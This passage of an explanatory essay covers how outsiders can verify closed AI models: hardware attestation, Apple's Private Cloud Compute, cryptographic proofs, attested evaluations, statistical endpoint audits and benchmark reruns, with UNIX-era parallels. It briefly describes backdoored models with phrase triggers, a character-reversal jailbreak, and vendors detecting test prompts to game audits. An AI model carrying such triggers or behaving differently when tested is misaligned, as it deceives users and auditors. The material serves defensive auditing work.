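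People who used UNIX through an account on a shared computer also had to trust whoever ran the machine, and Thompson's login backdoor would have worked against all of them. But the university or company that owned the machine could compare its files with another customer's, which made it hard for a vendor to give one customer a special version without being noticed. An AI vendor can run different software for a single customer for an afternoon, and nobody outside the company will have a copy to compare.

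### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The chip signs the statement with a private key, which it derives from a secret number that the manufacturer put in the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

Trask and colleagues describe the rest of the process. As the server starts, each layer of software computes a hash (a kind of checksum) of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs a report containing these hashes. The customer supplies a random number that the report must include, so the operator can't reuse an old report. The report also includes a new encryption key, which the customer can use to encrypt their data so that only the hashed software can decrypt it. Before sending any data, the customer compares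 the hashes with the values they expect.

If the builds are reproducible, a customer or an auditor can compile the published source and compute the expected hashes independently. Otherwise the customer knows that the server is running some fixed piece of software, but not what is in it. The software also has to be hard to change after it starts. An administrator who could log in could edit it and make the attestation report out of date, so attested servers normally have remote login disabled.

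The lowest layers usually stay closed. Trask and colleagues trust AMD or Intel for the processor's microcode and security firmware, which outsiders can't rebuild. They argue that the operator can't use this layer to target one customer, because it is identical for everyone with that hardware. However, a flaw in it would also affect everyone with that hardware. Google Cloud announced vulnerabilities in Intel's firmware for protected virtual machines in February 2026 and in AMD's equivalent technology in April. A customer should therefore reject reports from outdated firmware, even when the signature is valid.

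Trask and colleagues also say that a cloud company would need the chip maker's cooperation to cheat, but this holds only while the chip's keys stay secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge attestations from current Intel processors, so users still have to trust whoever runs the data centre. Intel (2025) responded that its protections still do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

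### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple originally ran it only on servers with its own chips. The design combines attestation with a public log and published binaries:

1. For every production release, Apple records the hashes of all the code in a log to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove them undetected.
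2. Each server attests to the software it has loaded, using a key that Apple certified after inspecting the hardware.
3. The user's device checks the certificate and looks for the server's hashes in the log. It encrypts the request only for servers that pass.
4. Apple publishes the binary images of the release. Researchers can check that an image matches its log entry, then take it apart.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, introduced a virtual research environment that lets anyone with a suitable Mac run and debug the server software. Apple also released the source code of some components, including the one that builds and checks attestations and the one that filters the servers' logs. The licence permits only limited use. Apple offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

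If the hardware and the checking software work as Apple describes, a user's request can reach only software that Apple has recorded in its log. Apple therefore can't add logging to a production server without either failing the check or leaving a permanent log entry that researchers can examine. PCC also restores some of the protection that UNIX customers got from identical discs. An outside company relays each request to hide the user's internet address, and Apple's load balancer handles the request without information about who sent it, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily steer a particular person's data to it.

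Outsiders still have to take several things on trust. Apple designs the chips, issues their certificates and operates the original service, so a user can't rely on the chip maker and the operator being separate companies. Apple also supplies the software that checks the attestations. It publishes that software's source, but an iPhone owner can't compile and install it, whereas a Solaris customer could do so with an open tool. Because Apple publishes only part of the server's source, researchers have to analyse most of the system as a binary.

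Another weakness is that a device may send data to software that no outsider has examined yet. Apple promised to publish each image within 90 days of its log entry, or when related software updates become available, whichever is sooner. The log at least prevents Apple from substituting a cleaner version later.

PCC was also never meant to verify how the model behaves. Researchers use demonstration models in the virtual environment. They can look for ways prompts might leak, but they can't learn from this whether the production model gives good medical advice.

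### Private Cloud Compute in 2026

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers, with NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Components that could leak user data if compromised now need attestations based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. This partly answers the objection that Apple vouches for itself, and makes it harder to cheat by breaking one company's chip. Apple also keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the service.

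Apple didn't specify in the announcement whether outsiders can read that ledger.

The software remains under Apple's control, and Apple promised to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Google and Apple also wrote an open-source version of the software that manages the host machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). But Apple said the Google-hosted service would gain its full protections gradually over a summer preview, with an updated security guide to follow later in the year. Therefore, not all of the 2024 guarantees applied to it from the first day.

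In July, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that a researcher at the security company had used Apple's virtual environment to find a flaw that compromised PCC's privacy guarantees. The finding earned a $150,000 reward. Attestation can't reveal a flaw in software that Apple published, so inspecting the software matters as much as checking the signatures.

Outsiders can't check how Apple prepares and certifies PCC servers, but Ernst & Young (2026) audited the process and found Apple's controls effective for the year to April 2026. The audit didn't cover physical security at three outside data-centre companies, and Ernst & Young gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. Under the notice at the front of the report, most outside readers aren't entitled to rely on it.

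Other companies offer parts of the same design. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public attestation policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model). Google now lets Intel check attestations in its place for one of its cloud products, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). Intel is independent of Google, but when the processors are Intel's, it is also vouching for its own chips. Google relied on an outside auditor for the first release of Private AI Compute, its counterpart to PCC, and planned to add more attestation later. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still found a substantial gap between demonstrations of such systems and production use.

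### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a particular model produced an answer, without relying on trusted hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it doesn't reveal the weights. Roughly, the vendor turns the model's arithmetic into a large set of equations, and the customer checks random combinations of them that would almost certainly fail if any step were wrong.

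Customers can check these proofs quickly, but vendors need a long time to make them. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (roughly a word or part of one) for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for one pass through the 13-billion-weight version. At zkLLM's rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days if every token needed a separate proof. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a vendor can in principle run all the tokens of a finished answer through the model in one pass.

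More recent figures are better, although they come from different hardware and aren't directly comparable. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for a 512-token input ranging from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. The system is part of a method for proofs about training, and the times cover only the operations in its proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large version, using ordinary processors and only 16 tokens of input. Even the 13-billion-weight model is about one sixtieth the size of Muse Spark Open, though Muse Spark uses only a fraction of its weights at a time.

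Researchers have looked for faster methods. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once, and each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for models up to the width of the smallest GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces the proof of the whole computation with a spot check, in which the vendor commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds to make a full proof with zkLLM. The customer receives about 3.4 megabytes and checks it in 12 milliseconds. The spot check gives weaker assurance than a full proof, but it is fast enough that a vendor could plausibly use it for ordinary traffic.

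In NanoZK, the customer also has to check the commitment against the model's announced identity, using information from outside the proof. A vendor could train a model with a hidden backdoor, commit to its weights, and supply a valid proof with every harmful answer. Each proof would rule out a switch to a cheaper model, which customers can otherwise only test for statistically, but it wouldn't show that the weights were safe or which data and methods had produced them.

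### Attested evaluations

To learn about safety from a commitment, an outsider needs test results for the same weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that supplies them (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the operator can't read. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that binds the score to hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, the software checks that the weights have the same hash and attaches the audit result to each answer.

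They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's servers, whose enclaves couldn't use graphics chips. Running the model in an enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, mostly because ordinary processors are so slow at this work. They also had to compress the weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 58.9% at higher precision. An attested score for a compressed model is thus imperfect evidence about the original, even with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from it.

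Newer graphics chips have their own protected mode, which removes most of this overhead. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used Intel processors with an NVIDIA H100 and measured less than 11% overhead for common operations. Their system can attest to training steps as well as tests and answers. It computes a fingerprint of the training data that stays the same whatever order the software reads the records in, so the data needn't fit in protected memory. A developer could use it to prove that a particular dataset went into a fine-tuning run without publishing the data. But the developer has to run the training inside the system from the start, and outsiders can't tell from a fingerprint whether the dataset contained copyrighted books or the answers to a test. The paper also excludes physical attacks on the hardware.

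In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test of this kind on a commercial closed-weight model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran it in an H100 enclave against private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Google didn't see the prompts, the evaluators didn't see the weights, and only aggregate scores came out. Both sides could hide parts of their code, as long as the hidden parts called only approved functions with no network access. The test was a large step up from a 2024 pilot of the same approach, which used GPT-2 and five test questions, although Flash Lite was one of Google's smaller models. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing earlier measurements.

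Google still chose which weights to load. Customers would need the public service's servers to attest to the same weights, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design, before they could apply the score to that service. They would also need to know the system prompt, since the same weights can behave quite differently under other instructions. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that signs one statement about the weights, another about the user's inputs, and a final one that binds both statements and the system prompt to the answer.

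| Method | What it ties together | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and running one's own copy | Published source and the program on the user's machine | The compiler and the hardware |
| Reproducible build | Published source and the vendor's binary | The compiler, and whether a server runs that binary |
| Diverse double-compiling | A compiler's source and its binary | That the second compiler lacks the same trap |
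| Attestation | Hashes of the loaded software and a particular server | The chip maker, its closed firmware and the server's physical security |
| Private Cloud Compute | Attested software and a binary that researchers can inspect | Apple's certificates and checking software, and the model's behaviour |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | A prompt, an answer and a committed set of weights | The safety and origin of the weights |
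| Attested evaluation | A test score and hashes of the weights, test code and test data | The hardware, the quality of the test, and whether customers get the same weights |
| Attested training step | Fingerprints of the data and starting weights, and the resulting weights | The hardware, the contents of the data and any earlier training |

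## Testing closed weights through their interface

Attestation and cryptographic proofs need the vendor's cooperation. Without it, a customer of a closed-weight model can still run black-box tests by sending prompts and studying the answers. UNIX customers could likewise test closed programs using only inputs and outputs, and even very crude tests found many faults.

### Random input to UNIX utilities

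In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters could crash or hang 25–33% of the UNIX utilities they tried. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) repeated the experiment on more systems. A program called fuzz produced a stream of random characters, which the researchers fed to one utility at a time. They counted a utility as failing if it crashed or got stuck in an endless loop, and ignored whether its output was correct. Fuzz could save each stream or regenerate it from a seed, so anyone with the same program could repeat a crash.

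The tests covered more than 80 utilities, including shells, compilers and text formatters, on nine platforms. Seven were commercial systems, and the other two were Linux and the GNU tools.

| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Failure rate | Did the team have source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunOS | 80 | 18 | 23% | Yes |
| HP-UX | 74 | 13 | 18% | Yes |
| AIX | 74 | 15 | 20% | No |
| Solaris | 70 | 16 | 23% | Yes |
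| IRIX | 60 | 9 | 15% | No |
| Ultrix | 80 | 17 | 21% | Yes |
| NEXTSTEP | 75 | 32 | 43% | No |
| Linux | 55 | 5 | 9% | Yes |
| GNU tools | 47 | 3 | 6% | Yes |

The commercial systems had an average failure rate of 23%. The three that the team had also tested in 1990 had improved (HP-UX the most, from 33% to 18%), but about 40% of the bugs reported in 1990 were still there in exactly the same form. The team had published those bugs with file names and line numbers.

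The team also sent random data to network services on three systems and to the servers that ran the graphical display, and none of them crashed. Of the 38 graphical applications the team tested on SunOS, 10 failed on random but valid keyboard and mouse events. A simulated memory shortage crashed 25 of 53 SunOS programs.

The team found crashes on every system but could classify their causes only where it had the source code, as it did for four of the seven commercial systems. By far the most common causes were errors with pointers and arrays, such as a loop that copied a line of input without checking whether the line fitted in the space reserved for it. The team had no source code for AIX, IRIX and NEXTSTEP, which accounted for 56 of the 128 failures in the table, so it could report only that those programs had failed.

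Miller and colleagues offered several explanations for the free software's lower failure rates. Large companies have to support more software, on more machines and in more old versions. The "elitist" explanation was that GNU had excellent programmers who enjoyed the work. GNU users could write to a named author, who usually answered, while a company's customers wrote to an anonymous address and might wait a year for a fix. Users with the source code could also find and fix bugs themselves.

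The study can't separate these explanations, and its comparison has other weaknesses. The team tested fewer GNU and Linux tools, leaving out some, such as `deroff`, `spell` and `units`, that each failed on at least four commercial systems. The team reports that GNU and Linux still did better when it excluded the utilities they lacked. The commercial systems also shared a lot of old AT&T and Berkeley code, so they were not seven independent trials, and Linux took many of its tools from GNU. However, the team ran the GNU tools on SunOS and NEXTSTEP, where the vendors' own tools failed at rates of 23% and 43%, so the closed kernels can't explain much of the difference.

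A later rerun gives less reason to credit open source itself. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) report 2020 tests in which 9 of 74 utilities failed on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on MacOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). Linux and FreeBSD are both open source, and Linux did slightly worse than in 1995. The 1995 and 2020 rates aren't directly comparable, because the list of utilities had changed and the largest inputs were about 100 megabytes instead of 100 kilobytes. Nine utilities failed only on inputs larger than the old maximum. Some of the bugs dated from 1994, so publishing source code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a bug in it.

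This time the team obtained the source of every utility that failed. It also tested 14 utilities rewritten in the newer language Rust, and three appeared to hang. The team learned from the source that two of these were only running very slow algorithms. One had finished 22% of its input after 34 hours. Someone with only the binary would have had trouble telling this from an endless loop.

### From crashes to answers

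An outsider learns less from random testing of a language model than of a UNIX utility. Any crash in a utility is a fault, so the fuzz team didn't need to know what a program was supposed to do. A language model returns text for almost any string, and somebody has to decide whether the text is wrong or harmful. Random characters also test very little of what people use models for, so testers have to write meaningful prompts and score the answers. Both steps can introduce errors.

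Tests are also harder to repeat. The fuzz team could run the same binary on a saved stream and see the same crash. A model's output is normally partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. The tester has to estimate how often each happens, and the vendor may change the model in the meantime.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with research on closed models.

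The *versioning problem* is that results from a model today may not apply to the model offered under the same name tomorrow. In one test of whether numbers are prime, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. Vendors also retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. A vendor could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version and keeping it available, but users would also need some assurance that the vendor was doing so.

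The *credit-assignment problem* arises because a customer tests a whole product, and the language model is only one part of it. The product may also have a hidden system prompt, web search, filters on its answers, and an undisclosed method of choosing words from the model's probabilities. If the product refuses a request, the customer can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to solve this problem.

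The *information-restriction problem* is that a model's text output leaves out much of what the model computed. For example, suppose a camper forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test the model's grasp of the physical world by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "leaves" and "water". The text output may not show this comparison, because the model's most likely answer may be neither word. Asking the model to state the probabilities doesn't help much, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computed.

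They then compare what closed and open weights allow for different research aims:

| Research aim | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if researchers can overcome the versioning problem | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only in principle, with versioning and credit assignment to overcome | Sufficient |
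| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, with all three problems to overcome | Sufficient |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | Insufficient | Sometimes sufficient, but may also require training data or code |

The table covers scientific claims, and an outsider checking a vendor's claim sometimes needs less than it lists. If the vendor says its product refuses certain requests, a test of the whole product is the right test, and it doesn't matter which part refuses. Credit assignment matters when the claim is about the model or its training. The versioning problem remains in both cases, because the outsider has to know that people are using the same product they tested.

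### Checking which model an endpoint serves

An endpoint is an address to which customers send requests for a particular model. Its operator can save money by answering with a cheaper model or a quantized version of the requested one, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Asking the model what it is doesn't work well as a check. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers often identified their family and developer, but were reliable about size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A system prompt that identified a model as Meta's Llama was usually enough to change its answer. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantized versions, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

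A better approach is to compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the standard early method:

1. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model.
2. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character or token.
3. The tester averages these counts within the trusted answers (A), within the endpoint's answers (B), and between the two groups (C), and calculates A + B − 2C. If both groups come from the same model with the same settings, the result should be close to zero.
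4. The tester shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates. If hardly any shuffle gives a result as large as the real one, the endpoint probably differs from the trusted copy.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Llama models, run by nine companies in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from its advertised Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper declares this interest and says that no tested company saw the results before publication.

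A failed test doesn't show that the operator was dishonest, because a watermark or an error in the settings can also change the answers. Passing doesn't prove much either. When Cai and colleagues tried the test on quantized versions of smaller models, it detected them less than 20% of the time.

A second method, the rank-based uniformity test of 2025, takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy. *DiFR* explains that if both come from the same model, the endpoint's answer should be equally likely to take any rank among the local ones. Sending one request per prompt makes an audit look more like ordinary traffic, which helps if the operator is trying to recognize auditors.

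Operators can also substitute another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The tester runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising its words are compared with that model's normal output. Honest operators use different settings, which tend to shift all their answers in the same direction, making them more surprising or less. The test therefore finds the temperature (the setting for randomness) that brings the whole batch as close as possible to normal. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest settings would plausibly produce.

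They tried the test on 26 endpoints they considered honest, all serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any endpoint. When they replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two older methods, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest configurations, detected none of this substitution in the short-answer settings where they were tried. One audit cost less than $0.16 in requests, plus a few minutes on a GPU.

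The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. For long answers from one deployment of that release, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of 400 requests were substituted. In 79–99% of audits, depending on the kind of request, the test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. A customer should therefore ask about such settings before alleging fraud.

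### When only the vendor has the weights

Mei and colleagues can run these tests because anyone can download Qwen and Gemma. Only the vendor has a trusted copy of a closed model, so an outsider needs something else to compare against. An audit of resellers, for example, can use the vendor's official service as the reference.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers and audited 24 endpoints from three of them. They mainly used LLMmap, which sends chosen prompts and matches the answers to a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two that advertised GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small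 open-weight model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was running. LLMmap flagged an endpoint running the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed a substitute in 5%. For model equality testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. These error rates are low enough that most of the eleven mismatches are probably real, but they don't establish a motive. In four of the eleven, LLMmap matched the endpoint to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply.

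A model served by a reseller can match the official version's fingerprint and still perform differently. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one was unusually far from the official version. The cause is unknown. A researcher who tested the model through one of these resellers would have badly underestimated it, even after checking its fingerprint.

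Auditors of resellers trust the vendor's official service. To check the vendor itself, an outsider can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which Gao and colleagues suggested as another use for their test. Running the test every hour on many endpoints is too expensive, so later researchers looked for cheaper ways to detect changes.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used the probabilities that some services return with their answers. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, asked for one token, and watched for lasting shifts in the probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but none on the 19 run by OpenAI. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so people who use open weights through someone else's server lose much of the stability they would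 have with their own copy. The researchers asked four operators about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI services, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always outputs its most likely token, but for a few prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model may output either. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of them appears. The tester finds some of these prompts by trial and error, records which tokens appear, and later repeats the prompts to check for a change.

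They monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog explained one of these changes by showing that Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The method detects a change but doesn't identify its cause, since a new graphics chip or software update can also break a tie. A Solaris customer could learn more from a checksum, which would detect any change to a program and identify the altered file.

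Even so, such monitoring could be useful to vendors as well as customers, because an honest vendor may not know exactly what it is serving. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Monitoring can only start on the first day of testing, so an outsider can't use it to check whether the service that day had the same weights as the model in the vendor's published report.

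### How many prompts a comparison needs

Customers usually care more about whether a model has become worse than whether it has changed at all. Suppose a model passed 70% of a customer's test prompts in spring, and the customer suspects that the rate is now 66%. To detect that difference with 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of prompts needed in each test is roughly

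n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.34) / (0.70 − 0.66)² ≈ 2,100.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term is the random variation in the two pass rates, and the last is the square of the difference between them. Because the difference is squared, telling 70% from 68% takes about 8,400 prompts per side. Using the same prompts both times can reduce these numbers, because the customer then needs to look only at prompts whose result changed.

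Many benchmarks are far too small for this. GPQA Diamond has only 198 difficult science questions. With that many on each side, a customer could reliably detect a fall from 70% only if it were at least about 13 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On GPQA Diamond, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen scored 42.93%. By the same formula, distinguishing those rates would take about 13,700 questions on each side. On a harder mathematics test, the scores were 14.44% and 3.33%, so the choice of questions can matter as much as their number.

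The statistical tests above need fewer requests than a benchmark because they use the whole text of each answer, while a benchmark records only whether the answer was right. But they react to changes that no customer would care about. A sensible procedure is to run one of these tests continuously and a large benchmark only when the test raises an alarm. The alarm needs a strict threshold, because a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

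### Refuting and confirming safety claims

If a vendor says its model will never explain how to make a certain poison, the claim is refuted if the model does so correctly even once. The tester doesn't need access to the weights or a theory of why the model answered. This case is the first row of the table from Michaelov and colleagues. It corresponds to the fuzz team's crashes on AIX, which proved that the programs were faulty even though nobody on the team could read their source code.

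Confirming the claim is much harder. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no harmful answer, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.1%. A service that handles 10 million such prompts a day could still give up to 10,000 harmful answers daily. Vendors more often claim that harmful answers are rare, and random samples can usefully support that claim for ordinary use.

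They give much less support to a claim about misuse, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. Zhang and colleagues tried an attack that reverses the characters in a harmful request and asks the model to decode it. On one set of requests, another model rated the harmfulness of answers from the official Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.90 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who used only plainly worded requests could easily miss this weakness. The resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so someone who tested through them would have underestimated the risk from Google's own service.

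A vendor could also defeat a test by recognizing it. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest operator could detect known benchmark prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A vendor could similarly send well-known safety prompts to a more cautious model. New, private prompts that resemble ordinary traffic make this harder but not impossible, and the vendor could still change the model after the test.

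Black-box tests are unlikely to find a fault like the extra password in Thompson's login backdoor. If that password had eight characters chosen at random from the 95 printable ones, a tester trying a million passwords a second would need about 210 years to try every possibility. A model could similarly behave well until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and there are vastly more possible prompts than passwords of that length.

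## Rerunning published evaluations with open tools

Vendors usually publish test scores when they release a model, and outsiders can try to repeat those tests instead of inventing new ones. Open evaluation tools make this much easier. SWE-bench Verified, a common test of coding agents, contains 500 tasks based on real problem reports from open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and the benchmark's scripts then run the project's own tests on the changed code. Anyone can download the tasks and scripts, so different testers can set the same problems and mark the answers the same way.

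SWE-bench doesn't prescribe a harness, so each tester decides what instructions and tools the agent gets and when to stop it. Testers also choose settings such as the temperature and the amount of reasoning. The vendor may have changed a closed model since its own test, or may run it with hidden prompts and filters. The model's training data may also have included the tasks and their solutions. An outsider who gets a different score has to rule out all of these causes before concluding that the vendor's claim was false.

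### Conformance suites for closed UNIX systems

Customers of closed UNIX systems could use public tests of this kind in the early 1990s. POSIX is a written standard for the interface between programs and UNIX-like operating systems. The US government adopted it for federal purchases in 1988, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a suite of tests for it. A bulletin from NIST (1991) explains how a vendor obtained a certificate:

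1. The vendor bought the suite and ran it privately until the system passed.
2. It hired an accredited laboratory to run the tests again.
3. The laboratory sent the results to NIST.
4. NIST evaluated them and issued a certificate for the configuration that the laboratory had tested.

By September 1991, IBM had certificates for AIX on two of its workstation models, and SCO had them for its UNIX on two portable computers. The certificates were based on black-box tests, so nobody needed the source code of either kernel. Hewlett-Packard, which sold its own UNIX, owned one of the seven accredited laboratories, but that laboratory had tested none of the systems on the first list of certificates.

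Customers could run the suite too. NIST (1995) let anyone who bought it use and modify it as they wished, but required the unedited version for any claim of conformance. Installing the suite and running the tests took less than five hours in total on a machine of moderate speed. Its log was detailed enough to trace most failures to particular lines of code. An IBM customer who doubted AIX's certificate could therefore repeat the whole test on their own computer.

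NIST could certify a system that had not passed a test for every requirement. It accepted the result "UNTESTED", which marked a requirement that nobody had written a test for. A laboratory could also overrule a failure if it documented that the suite or the standard was at fault, and NIST reviewed each of these cases. Anyone could ask NIST for a list of the failures. But NIST refused to certify a system that passed only after someone had patched it by hand.

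The certificate also covered only the programming interface, not how well the vendor's utilities handled bad input. Four years after AIX earned its first certificate, Miller and colleagues fed random characters to a set of AIX utilities, and 20% of them crashed or hung.

The Open Group, which owns the UNIX trademark, relies more on the vendor. In its guide to UNIX V7 certification, The Open Group (2015) calls formal testing a "self-test activity". The vendor runs the test suites without interruption and submits the full logs for audit. It must match every failure to an approved report of a fault in the specification, the suite or the certification system. It also warrants that the product conforms, so a false claim would be a breach of contract. The public can see the certificate and the vendor's conformance statement, but The Open Group keeps other details confidential.

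Outsiders need a licence to repeat these tests. The Open Group (2026) supplies its POSIX suites free to organizations that submit a product for certification, and gives open-source projects a free licence for twelve months. A sceptical customer qualifies for neither offer and would presumably have to pay.

### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes benchmarks of computer speed. Its members include companies whose products the benchmarks measure, such as AMD, IBM and Intel. SPEC supplies the test programs as source code, and the tester supplies the computer and the compiler. The current processor suites cost $3,000 for new customers and $750 for non-profits, and are free for accredited academic institutions (SPEC 2026). Unlike a DeWitt clause, the licence allows holders to publish results, provided they follow SPEC's rules or label the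 numbers as estimates.

SPEC's current rules require enough detail "to independently reproduce the results". Testers have to list the hardware, firmware and software, explain every setting they changed, and publish the configuration file. They run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower time. Ordinary customers must be able to obtain every component, so testers can't use a compiler that exists only inside the company. According to SPEC, a customer should be able to get similar performance with just the suite, the listed hardware and software, and the configuration file.

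SPEC doesn't employ independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest. But any member can ask for the raw files behind a public result, and the tester then has ten working days to supply them. Many members are competitors, so they have a good reason to check each other's results.

In February 2024 SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 Intel results from SPEC CPU 2017, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. SPEC wrote in the warning, reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program. SPEC ruled that the technique had "narrow applicability" and stopped publishing results that used it, but left the old ones in its database for reference. Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision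 and was focused on real workloads.

ServeTheHome expected the effect on overall scores to be fairly small, because the compiler had targeted only one of the suite's ten programs. TechRadar relayed an estimate of about 9% for one of the two overall integer scores and 4% for the other. The overall score is a geometric mean, so if one program runs *x* times as fast, the score rises by a factor of *x*^(1/10). A 9% rise therefore means that the program ran about 1.09^10 ≈ 2.4 times as fast. Customers who ran other programs would probably have seen no gain.

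A customer who bought the same computer and compiler could have repeated the flagged results, but they were misleading because buyers used the score to predict the speed of other programs. Similarly, a vendor can train an AI model on tasks very like those in a benchmark, and an outsider who reruns the benchmark will confirm the high score.

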